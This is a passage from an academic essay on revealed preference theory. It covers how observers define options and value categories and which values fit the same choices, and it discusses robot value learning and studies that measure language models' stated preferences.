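Bhattacharyya and colleagues use one method to cover all the possible rules. Here (x, A) means choosing x from the menu A. The observer decides which of the acts (x, A), (x, B) and so on are alike in the ways that matter to the person, and counts each group of like acts as one option. For example, taking an apple from a basket of two and taking one from a basket of three might form one group, and taking the only apple might form another.

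At one extreme, the observer treats every choice of x as the same option, whatever else is on the menu. This is the ordinary theory, and it makes both the polite guest and the restaurant customer look inconsistent. At the other extreme, the observer includes the whole menu in each option's description, so no option appears on more than one menu. Nobody can then be inconsistent, because a choice from one menu can't conflict with a choice from another. For example, "taking nothing from a basket with one apple" is an option only when that basket is the menu. The observer can construct a ranking that fits any record by giving a score of 1 to every option the person took and 0 to every option she passed over.

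An observer who writes the menu into the description of every option learns nothing from finding that a person's choices fit a strict ranking, because any choices would. Suppose there are three options, and he sees one choice from each of the four menus that contain at least two of them. There are 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 possible records. With coarse descriptions, which leave out the menu, only 6 of them fit a strict ranking. With four options, only 24 of 20,736 do. If he writes the menu into every option, all the records fit in both cases. He also can't predict a choice from a new menu, because every option on it is new.

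Bhattacharyya and colleagues also prove that dividing options more finely can make inconsistent choices consistent, but never the reverse. A consistency test therefore cannot show an observer that he has divided the options too finely.

In *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, Bossert and Suzumura (2008) try to keep the coarse descriptions by listing what good manners forbid. Each entry in the list pairs a menu with an option that a norm rules out on that menu. They call a person consistent if she always takes the best of the remaining options. On the menu {x, y}, the norm forbids the apple, so her taking nothing shows only that she obeyed the norm. On {x, y, z}, it forbids neither apple, so her taking one shows that she likes it at least as well as nothing. The two choices no longer conflict, and Bossert and Suzumura regard this as reconciling Sen with the standard theory.

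Bhattacharyya and colleagues doubt that it is one. They object that people sometimes break norms, as a guest might if he loves mangoes and hasn't eaten one for five years. More importantly, the observer can draw up the list only if he already knows which norms the guest cares about, which was Sen's point. Bossert and Suzumura also allow any list that leaves at least one option open on each menu, so an observer who wrote the list after seeing the choices could forbid everything the guest didn't take, and every record would pass.

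Simplicity might guide an observer who knows nothing about norms. In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) allow a person to have several rankings and look for the smallest number that explains all her choices. The restaurant customer needs two, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without, which agrees with the natural explanation. With N options, N − 1 rankings are always enough, and for large N almost all possible records require that many, so an explanation with only two is informative.

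The method does badly with someone who always orders the second-cheapest wine. He may simply want to save money and believe that the cheapest wine is undrinkable, but Kalai and colleagues need four rankings to explain his choices from every possible selection of 16 wines. They agree with Sen that observers who learn of a motive they had missed should correct their description of the options, even when the choices already looked consistent.

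### Broome and Maurice

The British philosopher John Broome based his answer instead on what it is rational to care about. His example is Maurice, whose preferences seem to run in a circle. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, visit Rome than go mountaineering, and go mountaineering than stay at home. Sightseeing bores him and mountains frighten him, but he thinks it cowardly to stay at home when he could be climbing.

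Maurice can answer that staying home after turning down Rome isn't the same as staying home after turning down the mountains. He then has four options, which he ranks from best to worst: home instead of Rome, Rome, mountaineering, home instead of mountaineering. But Filipović's *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* explains Broome's warning that such redescription can leave the requirements of rationality empty, because anyone whose preferences run in a circle could defend them in the same way.

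Broome therefore counted two options as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If it is rational to mind being a coward, Maurice is consistent. If his only reason were that "Alps" comes before "Rome" in the alphabet, the two ways of staying at home would count as one option and his preferences would be circular.

This stops the endless splitting, but the observer now needs a view about what is worth caring about before he can record anything. Two observers might watch the same dinner, agree about everything the guest does, and still record different data because they disagree about whether it is reasonable to care about leaving the last apple. The one who thinks it is reasonable records her choices as consistent, while the one who thinks it is irrational records a violation of the weak axiom.

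The rule can also hide the values that an observer is looking for. Hudík mentions in *When x Becomes x′* that some Chinese buyers are reluctant to trade at prices containing a four, because the word for "four" sounds like the word for "death". A woman at an auction might normally choose a vase over a lamp, but choose the lamp if the vase is lot number 4. If caring about the number is irrational, Broome's rule treats the vase as the same option whatever its number, which makes her choices inconsistent. Yet her choices are predictable, and her dread of the number is the kind of thing the observer hoped to discover. Broome was asking what rationality requires of people, and his rule may be right for that purpose. It suits an observer less well, because people often care about things that Broome would consider silly.

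### Is a preference a pattern or a state of mind?

An observer could avoid passing judgement on Maurice by asking only what in fact makes a difference to his choices. Whether the observer can do this and still treat preferences as patterns in choice is part of a long dispute between behaviourists and mentalists, described in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2012). Behaviourists hold that the preferences and beliefs in economic theory merely redescribe what people do. Mentalists, including Dietrich and List, hold that preferences and beliefs are real, as electrons are, though nobody observes them directly.

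The behaviourist position is the constitutive claim, limited to economics. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, rejects this position but distinguishes it from a general denial of mental states. On this position, an economist who tells a waiter that she prefers red wine may well mean that she has a certain attitude to it, but when she ascribes the same preference to consumers in her research, she means only that they would choose red wine in certain circumstances.

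Critics object that nobody can infer preferences from choices without knowing the chooser's beliefs. In an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, Sam mistakes wasabi for avocado cream and eats a whole spoonful. An observer who concludes that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful will predict Sam's future meals poorly.

Thoma (2020) accepts the point in *In defence of revealed preference theory* but thinks it does the theory little damage. In her view, it shows that economists need a limited form of mentalism, in which they take account of people's beliefs when describing their options. A preference can still be a pattern in people's choices among those options. Beck quotes her two conditions for describing options. The description should be consistent with the person's beliefs about the available actions and their consequences, provided that those beliefs are consistent with one another.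 It should also include any feature the person perceives that affects their choices, meaning that in some situation they would choose differently if they believed the feature was absent instead of present.

Under these conditions, the observer describes Sam as choosing to eat what seemed to be avocado cream. The description of the dinner guest's choice includes the fact that the apple was the last one, because she would have chosen differently had she believed there was another. It omits the colour of the basket if that never affects what she takes. The observer doesn't need to know whether she is polite, afraid of gossip or superstitious about empty baskets, or to decide whether cowardice ought to matter to Maurice.

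However, the conditions are very permissive. Suppose Maurice had no thought of cowardice and simply chose differently whenever mountaineering was on offer. Its availability would still affect his choice, so it would still belong in the description, and his preferences would still form a consistent ranking. If economists apply the conditions without limit, they seem to allow any reversal that depends on what else is available, and consistency would no longer distinguish reasonable people from muddled ones. The observer would still have to find out which features of a menu affect what people choose, since most features of most menus do not.

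Beck objects that Thoma doesn't explain why a feature belongs in the description whenever it affects the choice. The obvious explanation, he argues, is that the person's motives or preferences respond to that feature. If so, an economist who follows Thoma is gathering information about motives without calling it that. The philosopher Roberto Fumagalli openly asks for the same information when he says that a feature belongs in the description only if the person's preferences track it.

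Beck is probably right that the two approaches would pick out the same features, but this doesn't prove that Thoma has covertly relied on motives. An engineer can find out that steam sets off a smoke alarm by boiling a kettle under it, without knowing how the alarm works. An observer can likewise find out that being the last apple matters by varying the number of apples. He will find it harder to leave out the guest's beliefs. If she overlooks a second apple behind a banana, she will behave as though only one were left, and he won't be able to tell why by counting the fruit.

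Critics also object to economists using preferences to explain choices. If a preference is just a pattern of choosing, then "he ordered falafel because he preferred it" seems to mean that he ordered it because he ordered it. In *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, Vredenburgh (2019) replies that this objection relies on the wrong view of explanation. On the unificationist view she recommends, a theory can explain many separate facts by showing that they fit a few common patterns, without naming their causes.

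Beck considers a different defence, on which one choice can cause another. Suppose a woman prefers coffee to tea, and also prefers a coin toss that might win her coffee to one that might win her tea. If someone jogs her arm and she picks up the tea by accident, she would presumably still pick the coin toss for coffee, because whatever produces her choices hasn't changed. Beck concludes that the two choices normally go together because they have a common cause, and that economists should use "preference" to mean something like this cause.

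He adds that such a preference need not be a conscious thought. In another of Thoma's examples, a woman drinks coffee on ordinary days and tea before important meetings, to calm her nerves. Thoma doubts that she ever forms an attitude as detailed as "coffee when I have no meeting, tea when I have one". Beck answers that a preference could be the whole process that makes her respond to meetings, including parts she isn't aware of. If an observer sees her only on ordinary days, "coffee above tea" fits every recorded choice but misdescribes that process. This is only a small problem for a behaviourist who counts the choices she *would* make, since those include tea before a meeting.

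Behaviourists have more trouble with an example that Beck takes from the philosopher Francesco Guala. Neither Tony nor Vince gives money for the neighbourhood's Christmas fair. Tony doesn't give because he expects nobody else will, and he regrets that the fair won't take place. Vince doesn't give because he hates Christmas fairs. If the neighbours started to give, Tony would probably join them and Vince would not. A behaviourist can say that the two men have different preferences because they would choose differently then. But Tony's regret is evidence of the difference before anyone gives, and Beck argues that a mentalist can readily explain why, whereas a behaviourist can't.

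### Options as bundles of properties

*Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (Dietrich and List, 2016) makes the description of options part of the theory of choice. In its model, a person pays attention to some properties of the options, ignores the rest, and chooses the option whose relevant properties she most prefers. A property may belong to the option itself, such as being an apple, or relate the option to its context, such as being the last one in the basket.

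For the dinner guest, two properties may be enough: whether she gets some fruit and whether she empties the basket. Suppose she most prefers to get fruit without emptying the basket, then to go without fruit, and least prefers to empty the basket. Both of her choices follow from this ranking, and so does the prediction that she will also leave the last peach in a basket she has never seen. Dietrich and List emphasise that properties can recombine in new ways, which helps in predicting choices in contexts that nobody has observed. An observer who defined each option by the whole menu could not make such a prediction.

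The observer still has to work out which properties matter to the woman. In the version of Sen's case that Bhattacharyya and colleagues discuss, the tray holds several pears and a single apple, and the polite guest takes a pear because he follows a rule against taking the only fruit of its kind. The woman's two choices with the apples fit both that rule and a rule against emptying the basket. To tell them apart, the observer could offer her one apple among several pears.

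Dietrich and List also let the context affect which properties a person attends to, as when the same offer attracts her under one wording but not another. People do seem to behave like this, but allowing for it gives the observer a second explanation for almost any reversal. Perhaps the guest always cares about manners, or perhaps she thinks about them only when a basket is nearly empty. Unless the observer limits in advance how her attention may shift, he can again explain whatever she does.

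### Can the options be "commonly defined"?

The four-step argument begins with the observer and the person sharing a definition of the alternatives. A list of physical objects can't provide that definition, since no two occasions are exactly alike. People also treat physically similar things as different, such as two identical paintings, one of which they believe is a forgery. Hudík proposes that two options are the same for a person when they match in every characteristic she perceives and pays attention to.

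Hudík also claims that being indifferent between two things is nothing more than seeing them as the same. This seems too strong, because a diner can be indifferent between two soups while knowing that one is tomato and the other leek. But an observer who counts two options as one does assume that their differences would not make the person prefer one to the other. This weaker point is enough to cause trouble for the argument, because the assumption is already a claim about her preferences. If the observer and the person share a definition of the options, he has therefore learned part of her values before watching her choose.

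Experimenters can sometimes come close to a shared definition of the options by controlling the situation. Andreoni and Miller told their students exactly what each token was worth to each person. But people gave much less in the double-blind studies that Andreoni and Miller set aside. For many of those people, keeping the money when nobody could find out may have been a different option from keeping it when someone could.

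In other cases, an observer can treat his list of options as a hypothesis. When he sees a reversal, he can add a feature that might explain it, then test the new description on menus he didn't use to come up with it. If the guest also leaves the last peach and the last plum, the observer has some reason to think he divides up the options as she does. This way they can reach a shared definition, at least for a limited range of choices, even though they couldn't have started with one.

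Such a definition always remains open to revision. Bhattacharyya and colleagues observe that a reversal shows only that two claims can't both be true: that the observer has described the options in the way that matters to the person, and that she chooses consistently among them. Because people may care about anything, the observer can never be certain that the second claim is false. He can say only that her choices are inconsistent if his account of her concerns is correct and complete. A consistent record doesn't prove that account right either. If he has seen the polite guest only at tables with full baskets, he will wrongly conclude that she always chooses an apple over nothing.

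## Does a fixed set of categories force values into it?

After deciding when two options count as the same, an observer must still choose which of their features to record. This choice again raises the main objection to the four-step argument, that an observer who fixes categories in advance forces a person's values into them.

The objection combines three complaints, and a remedy for one may not address the others. The observer may leave a value off the list and attribute its influence to one that is on it. The list may include a value under a name that means something else to the person being observed. Or the person may care about something that isn't a ranking of outcomes, such as settling disputes by a vote.

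### A promise recorded as generosity

Suppose again that the woman gives only because of her promise to her mother, which was to send the charity 30 dollars a month. The observer knows how much she keeps (k) and how much the charity receives (g). He assumes that she maximises

U = (1 − a) ln k + a ln g,

where the number a, between 0 and 1, is the weight she puts on the charity. He calls it her generosity.

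If she has M dollars and sends x of them, she keeps M − x. If a sponsor multiplies her gift by m, the charity receives mx. The best gift is the one at which another dollar sent gains her as much as it costs her:

a/x = (1 − a)/(M − x), which gives x = aM.

She should therefore always send the same share of her money, whatever the sponsor does. In January she sends 30 dollars out of 100, so the observer estimates that a is 0.3.

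| Month | She has | What has changed since January | Predicted gift | Actual gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 100 | A sponsor doubles her gift | 30 | 30 |
| March | 200 | She has had a pay rise | 60 | 30 |
| April | 60 | She has lost some of her work | 18 | 30 |
| May | 100 | The charity has closed, and another doing the same work asks for money | 30 | 0 |

February seems to confirm the estimate, and many more months like it would make the observer very confident. Her generosity then seems to fall to 0.15 in March and rise to 0.5 in April. If he has no category for promises, he may conclude that money made her less generous and hardship made her more so.

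A consistency test wouldn't reveal his mistake. Her choices from January to April satisfy GARP, so by Afriat's theorem some increasing function of k and g fits all four months exactly, and he could replace his formula with that function. But in May she faces the same sums as in January and gives nothing, because she feels the promise has lapsed. No function of the sums alone explains this, unless she is indifferent between giving 30 dollars and giving nothing. One extra feature, "sends the charity the promised 30 dollars", would explain all five months, but the observer had no reason to add it based on January and February.

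### Noticing that something is missing

An observer might at least be able to tell when none of his categories fits. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, developed a method for this and tested it on a robot arm. In their main example, a person guides the arm as it carries a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's program scores each path on three features: how efficient it is, how close the cup stays to the table, and how well it avoids a laptop. It assumes that a person chooses path x with a probability proportional to

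exp(−β θ·Φ(x)).

Here Φ(x) lists the path's cost on each of the three features, and θ lists the weight the person gives each feature. The number β measures how closely her movements follow those weights. If β is very large, she almost always picks the path with the lowest cost. If β is 0, every path is equally likely, so her movements give no information about the weights.

Earlier methods usually fixed β in advance, and so treated every movement as evidence about θ. Bobu and colleagues estimated β and θ together. They kept the length of θ at 1, because doubling every weight and halving β would otherwise produce the same predictions. The estimate pairs a high β with weights that explain a movement well. If no weights explain it, β is low for all of them, and the robot can stop and ask what the person wants, or ignore the movement.

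Twelve people gave demonstrations on a real robot arm. When the researchers asked them to keep the cup away from the laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations led to high confidence in the right weights. When the researchers also asked them to keep the cup away from their own bodies, something the robot's list did not include, β was low for all weights.

The method can also handle a push on a moving arm. The program compares the effort of the push with the least effort that would have changed the listed features by the same amount. Pushing sideways is an inefficient way to lower a cup, so a sideways push suggests that the person is trying to do something else. In a further study with twelve participants, the robot sometimes lacked the feature they were trying to correct, such as the angle of the cup. On those tasks, the new method left the robot's behaviour significantly closer to the target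 than the usual method did, and on the other tasks the two did about equally well. The robot still had no way to represent a tilted cup, so the improvement came from not learning the wrong thing from the corrections.

The method fails when a listed feature varies with the missing one. When people started from a different position, some of the paths that avoided their bodies also avoided the laptop, and the program inferred with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. The same would happen with the promise. In January and February, the generosity weight explains the woman's gifts perfectly, so the estimate of β would be high. Bobu and colleagues warn that a richer set of features makes such mistakes more likely, because it can explain more behaviour for the wrong reason. Only more human input, preferably of different kinds, would reveal them.

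The program's confidence could also fall when the right feature was on the list. It measured closeness to the table by adding up the distance at every point on the path, so the ideal path went straight down and then skimmed along the tabletop. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which seemed more natural, and the program treated their single demonstrations as careless. It found the right weights only when it combined all twelve demonstrations. The participants and the programmers meant slightly different things by keeping the cup "close to the table".

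### The same name for different things

That mismatch was small, and a better formula would probably fix it. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, described a deeper one in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). He argues that people's values are about things as their own model of the world represents them, and that an observer's model may contain nothing that corresponds to those things.

Wentworth imagines a person as an ideal reasoner who pictures the world as a network of causes and effects. This person can't directly observe most of the variables in the network, such as other people's happiness, and has to infer them from what she sees and hears. Her utility depends on the hidden variables themselves, so she wants other people to be happy, not just look happy to her. But she can only choose the action that is best according to her estimates.

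This makes it easy for an observer to record the wrong thing. Suppose he lists "children cured" as a feature and measures it by the charities' published figures. The woman reads the same figures and always gives to the charity that reports the most cures, so his category fits every choice she makes. If one charity then invents the highest figure and he is giving money on her behalf, he will send it there. She would be appalled, because she cared about the figures only as evidence of children cured.

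In Wentworth's example, an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks him to rank them. He ranks worlds low when their pictures show mass graves, but he doesn't notice the killing in worlds where nobody photographed it. The AI concludes that he prefers massacres that go unreported.

Better measurement would help in both cases, because cured children and murdered people exist whether or not anyone notices them. It wouldn't help with Wentworth's example of someone who values the happiness of ghosts. Suppose a man leaves rice at his grandfather's grave every week to keep the ghost content. An observer who doesn't believe in ghosts could record that the man values leaving rice, or that he values his own peace of mind. The man would reject both descriptions, and he would refuse a pill that gave him peace of mind while the ghost went hungry. The observer's own model contains nothing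 that the man's value could be about, but if the observer adopts the man's model, he will make bad predictions about what happens to the rice. Wentworth's "pointers problem" is to work out which things in the world, if any, correspond to the variables in someone else's model.

He thinks the problem can sometimes be solved. The concept of a tree describes a pattern found all over the Earth, and even an alien could recognise it, because examining one tree helps to predict what others are like. An observer and a shopper probably mean much the same by "apples" and "5 dollars", but are less likely to agree on what "honour" means.

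Someone who defines values by decisions can reply that refusing the pill is itself a decision. The man's possible choices then do distinguish the ghost's contentment from his own peace of mind, provided the observer thinks to offer the pill. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't cover everything people care about. Wentworth values the happiness of people he will never meet, including some whose lives will never depend on anything he does. De Font-Reaulx, in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2023), likewise argues that people care about much more than their actions can show, so an AI would have to predict the rest of their values from a limited sample. Such predictions depend heavily on the categories. An observer who files the woman's gifts under "concern for children" will infer that she cares about children she has never heard of, while one who files them under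 "promises" will not.

### Values without a price

In the models so far, enough of one good thing can make up for the loss of another. But many people say they have some values they will not trade for anything else, especially money. In 1997 the psychologists Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca called these *protected values*. For example, someone might refuse to let a species die out, however much profit that would bring.

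The logit model handles protected values poorly. Suppose a businessman makes the woman 100 offers of between 10 and 1,000 dollars to break her promise, and she refuses them all. The observer can't find a best estimate of the weight she gives the promise, because a larger weight always makes the 100 refusals more probable. A computer will report a huge number that depends mainly on when it stopped searching.

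The observer could drop the exchange rate and assume that she ranks options first by whether they keep the promise, and looks at the money only to break ties. This is still a ranking, so refusing to trade doesn't by itself show that a value can't be a ranking.

Baron and Spranca noted that protected values often concern what a person does herself, apart from the result. Suppose a woman could get two other people to keep their promises by breaking her own. She may well refuse, but an observer who ranks outcomes by the number of promises kept would predict that she agrees. He can fix the ranking by counting "I broke my promise" as part of the outcome, but then the outcome includes how it came about.

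An experiment that Philip Tetlock and colleagues published in 2000 is harder to fit into a ranking. Participants read about a hospital administrator who could spend a large sum on saving a boy's life or keep it for other hospital needs. They judged him more harshly if he saved the boy after long deliberation than if he did so at once. When he instead had to choose between two sick boys, they thought better of him for taking a long time. Participants apparently thought that a decent person wouldn't seriously consider keeping the money, and a record of the available options and the choices made would leave that judgment out.

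A refusal to trade may mean only that a value has a very large weight, even if the person describes it as absolute. Baron and Sarah Leshner found in 2000 that people will often give up a protected value when the harm to it is very small or very unlikely. An observer could check for this by varying the size and probability of the harm as well as the price.

### Valuing a way of deciding

In *Ah Motiva 2* (2025), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who also writes about AI alignment, describes *process values*, which concern how to decide and leave open what to decide. His example is wanting a parliamentary system of government. Someone who values parliament wants its members to hear different views, argue and negotiate before they settle a question. This value doesn't determine how large the budget should be or what the law should forbid.

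Suppose a village committee votes 7 to 4 to spend its money on a well, and a member who voted for a clinic helps to dig the well. The next year the committee votes 7 to 4 for a clinic, and she helps to build it, although she voted for a second well. An observer who records only which project she works on will conclude that her preference switched from wells to clinics. If he also looks at her votes, he will find that she worked against her own preference both times. Her conduct is still consistent, because she helps with whichever project wins the vote.

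Benson-Tilsen accepts that an observer could work out a ranking of outcomes from a parliament's decisions after they were made. To write down that ranking beforehand, the observer would need a language for describing situations that nobody has met yet, and might have to simulate the whole debate. A person can value parliament now without having even an implicit opinion on most of the questions it will settle.

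This is a good argument against treating every value as a ranking of outcomes. It is a weaker argument against the claim that values are patterns in decisions, because supporting the winner of each vote is such a pattern. The observer can add the feature "chosen by vote" and, once he knows the result, predict what the committee member will work on next year. Prediction becomes harder when it is unclear what counts as a proper vote, for example if members start voting by phone or a computer drafts the proposals. Benson-Tilsen stresses that a process value must extend to new technology and even to new ways of thinking, or other values will take over. The people who hold the value have to work out how it should extend.

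For a similar reason, he warns against defining "value" precisely at the start of an inquiry. He grants that a precise definition directs attention to clear cases and makes them easier to analyse. But he compares the resulting concept to "a small patch of a net, which is to say, not a net", because it can no longer connect with everything it has to explain. He recommends using several provisional concepts and expecting to revise them.

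His example of friendship shows what one narrow definition would leave out. A friendship consists partly of habits of attention, such as noticing the friend across a street, and of skills that work best in her company. These habits can revive a friendship that has faded. An observer who lists "spends time with friend" as a feature records one effect of these habits and skills, and may conclude after a month without a meeting that the friendship is over.

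### What the answer format does

The categories in a study include the answers people are allowed to give. Researchers can easily test how these options affect a language model's answers, because they can ask it the same question thousands of times in different forms. The results don't transfer directly to people, but they show how much a method can affect its findings.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes drawn from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 percent fall in global poverty. They asked which outcome the model would prefer and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They repeated each question, also with the order reversed, and fitted a utility to each outcome. In their statistical model, the utility of outcome x varies around an average μ(x) with a spread σ(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

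Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)],

where Φ here is the cumulative normal distribution. Larger models' answers fitted this formula better, and fewer than 1 percent of the triples sampled from the largest models formed cycles. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent value systems emerge as models grow.

Some of the fitted values were disturbing. For each country, the formula a ln N + b gave the utility of saving N lives, which made it possible to calculate how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, saving about 10 American lives had the same utility as saving 1 Japanese life.

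A large ratio can come from a slight preference for one country if the number of lives has little effect on the model's answers. When a is the same for two countries, a ratio of 10 means that their values of b differ by a × ln 10, or about 2.3a. Changing the country then affects the utility as much as multiplying the number of lives by ten. If the number of lives has little effect, a is small, and so is the difference in b.

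Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the utilities changed when they varied the language, spelling, wording and labels of the questions, or put long passages about software before them. The utilities were highly correlated across all these variations. None of the checks allowed the model to answer that it had no preference.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, did allow a neutral answer. They had GPT-4o compare the lives of people from the same 11 countries, using every pair in both directions. On a four-point scale, which forced it to favour one side, its answers again produced a hierarchy of countries. On a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, it chose the neutral answer in 100 percent of comparisons, so every country received the same score. Khan and colleagues averaged the ratings rather than calculating exchange rates, so their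 four-point result reproduced the unequal treatment of countries but not the 10-to-1 ratio.

They take this as evidence that the model constructs its answers in response to the format. But forcing a choice can't be the whole explanation. A model that picked at random would favour each country equally often, and the fitted utilities would be equal, so GPT-4o must have had some tendency to favour certain countries when it had to choose. Its neutral answers could be what it learned to say about a sensitive subject, and Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that it may deny such preferences when asked directly. However, a value, in the sense used here, can guide many different decisions, so a tendency that disappears once "no preference" is available is poor evidence of one.

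Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, found that allowing neutral answers can also improve a measurement. They asked 24 models to compare 16 values in the abstract, and then to choose between actions in dilemmas involving the same values. When the models could answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions, they did so between 48.2 and 100 percent of the time. The researchers excluded these answers and ranked the values using the rest. For many models, this ranking matched their forced choices in the dilemmas much better than a ranking made without the neutral options. For one large Llama model, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. The remaining abstract answers apparently reflected something that also affected the models' choices in the dilemmas.

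For many models, the correlation fell to around zero or below when they could also give neutral answers to the dilemmas, because too few decisive answers remained to support a ranking. The 16 values came from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI, so the test could not reveal a value that neither company had mentioned.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether fitted utilities extend to new cases in *Incoherent Values?*. They took outcomes from Mazeika's list and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. A model that prefers an outcome to some alternative should also prefer an improved version of it. They compared 100 such sets with 30 fixed alternatives and counted how often a model's preference for the outcome never fell as the outcome improved. GPT-5.4 passed 41.3 percent of the time without step-by-step reasoning and 58.6 percent with it. The test is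 strict because one small dip in preference among the seven versions counts as a failure.

Ajayi and colleagues dropped outcomes with no natural scale from worse to better, such as jobs, films and legal rights for AIs. They had good reasons, but this also limited their test of coherence to values that come in degrees.

However, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, found stable preferences, including an aversion to tedious work, in 20 models that had to carry out the tasks they chose. These preferences were stronger and more coherent in more capable models. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), models chose between investments with different returns and risks. Moving an option within the menu or adding a clearly inferior third option could change how strongly a model preferred one investment to another, but the order of its preferences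 stayed fairly stable. Rankings of options that are far apart in value therefore seem more trustworthy than exact weights or rankings of near-ties.

### Lists of human values

Psychologists who study people's values also have to choose categories. The best-known list comes from Shalom Schwartz, who proposed ten basic values in 1992: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. He derived them largely from theory, by asking what people need as biological creatures and what groups need to cooperate and survive. He then tested the list by surveying people in many countries, who rated how important items such as "social justice" were as guiding principles in their lives.

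In 2012 Schwartz and colleagues divided the same range of values into 19 categories. They split benevolence into caring for the people close to you and being someone they can depend on. This would help an observer of the woman with the promise, because her promise to her mother belongs under dependability on the new list, whereas both the promise and her affection for her mother would count mainly as benevolence on the old one. Schwartz had always maintained that values form a circular continuum, with compatible values next to each other, and that where to divide it is partly a matter of convenience.

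Other psychologists start from ordinary language, on the theory that people have words for whatever matters to them. They collect words for values from a dictionary, ask people to rate how important each one is, and use statistics to group words whose ratings tend to rise and fall together. In 2002 Toivo Aavik and Jüri Allik applied this method to Estonian and found six groups, which they named benevolence, self-enhancement, broadmindedness, hedonism, conservatism and self-realisation.

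The list overlaps considerably with Schwartz's, despite their very different origins. But Walter Renner's 2003 study of German value words produced a separate group for religiosity, whereas Schwartz's list includes religious devotion under tradition. An observer using Schwartz's ten values could therefore mistake a devout woman for one attached to old customs.

A list of values drawn from the dictionary still depends on its author's decisions. Someone has to judge which words name values and how many groups to keep. A language may also have no single word for something its speakers care about, so the list can leave it out. Interviews can suggest further categories, but someone still has to decide how to sort the answers.

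The choice of categories can change the conclusions. Khan and colleagues grouped 65 countries by their scores on six cultural dimensions, such as individualism and attitudes to uncertainty, and then regrouped them using every smaller subset of the six. With only a few dimensions, the groups matched the full grouping little better than chance, both for human survey data and for language models' answers. Two researchers who each measured a couple of dimensions could therefore disagree about which countries resemble each other without either making an error. The match was bound to improve as more dimensions were included, so the study doesn't show that six are enough.

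### Which complaints can an observer answer?

Defenders of the four-step argument can point out that every description needs categories. The woman uses them herself when she says that she gives because of a promise. It is therefore unreasonable to demand that an observer describe her choices without categories, but the observer's list of categories can still be poor. Unlike the observer's description, hers predicts that she will give nothing in May.

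A better reply is that observers can revise their categories when predictions fail. This largely answers the complaint about missing values, as long as the missing value sometimes leads to a different choice than the listed one would. The pay rise in March gives the observer reason to look for another explanation, and the closure of the charity helps him find it. If he can arrange such situations himself, he needn't wait years for them to occur. Revision also helps when the observer and the person mean different things by the same word, if some choice would distinguish the two meanings. For example, the woman would stop giving to the charity with invented figures once she learned the truth. But if her choices never affect a stranger's happiness, no prediction will fail over it, and the observer could keep the wrong category indefinitely.

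A program can also learn features from data instead of relying on a handwritten list. This too mainly answers the complaint about missing values. The route model in Google Maps, for example, picked up many differences between roads that its designers had not described. But Bobu and colleagues caution that any model, learned or not, may lack whatever motivated a particular action. A learned feature also may not match anything in the person's own thinking, as with the route model's reward for the gated street in Nottingham.

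Neither revision nor learning can turn a process value into a complete ranking of outcomes, because the person who holds it has not yet ranked them. An observer can still include ways of deciding as features and predict that the committee member will support whichever project wins the vote. But he can't infer next year's winner from her values, because which project she supports depends on the vote.

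## Which different values fit the same choices?

Suppose the observer divides up the options as the woman does, his list of features leaves nothing out, she never makes a mistake, and he can watch her for as long as he likes. More than one set of values will still fit everything she does. Some of these sets differ only in their units, as miles differ from kilometres, but others describe people who want different things and would act differently if their circumstances changed.

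### Order, scale and zero

Suppose the woman can decide, at no cost to herself, how much a sponsor sends to the malaria charity, and she prefers 40 dollars to 30 and 30 to nothing. As long as her choices involve no risk, they reveal only how she ranks the three amounts (an ordinal utility), so scores of 100, 2 and 1 fit her choices as well as 3, 2 and 1. The observer can't tell whether the step from nothing to 30 dollars matters more to her than the step from 30 to 40.

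Risky choices tell him more. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that someone whose choices between gambles meet a few conditions acts as if she maximised *expected utility*. That is, she multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results, and takes the gamble with the highest total. Suppose the observer offers her either a sure 30 dollars for the charity or a ticket that pays it 40 dollars with probability p and otherwise nothing, and she is indifferent when p is 0.8. If he scores nothing as 0 and 40 dollars as 1, then 30 dollars must score 0.8. The step from nothing to 30 dollars is therefore four times as large as the step from 30 to 40. (It may be that large partly because she dislikes taking chances. The theory doesn't separate this from how much she cares.)

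The 4-to-1 ratio holds whatever scores he starts with, but he chose the 0 and the 1 himself. He could multiply every utility by the same positive number, or add the same number to all of them, without changing how the gambles rank. Similarly, Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and degree sizes, but whichever of two warmings is larger in Celsius is also larger in Fahrenheit.

This freedom doesn't affect his predictions of what she will do, but it prevents him from comparing how much she cares about things with how much anyone else does. A neighbour could care ten times as much about everything and still make the same choice as her in every situation.

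### Beliefs traded against values

An expected utility combines probabilities with utilities, and the observer sees only their combined effect. Suppose malaria spreads more after heavy rains, and the sponsor offers the charity extra money that depends on next season's weather. The woman is indifferent between 10 dollars if the rains are heavy and 20 dollars if they are light. She may think heavy and light rains are equally likely, but that a dollar matters twice as much in a wet year because more children fall ill. Or she may think a dollar matters equally in both kinds of year, but that heavy rains are twice as likely.

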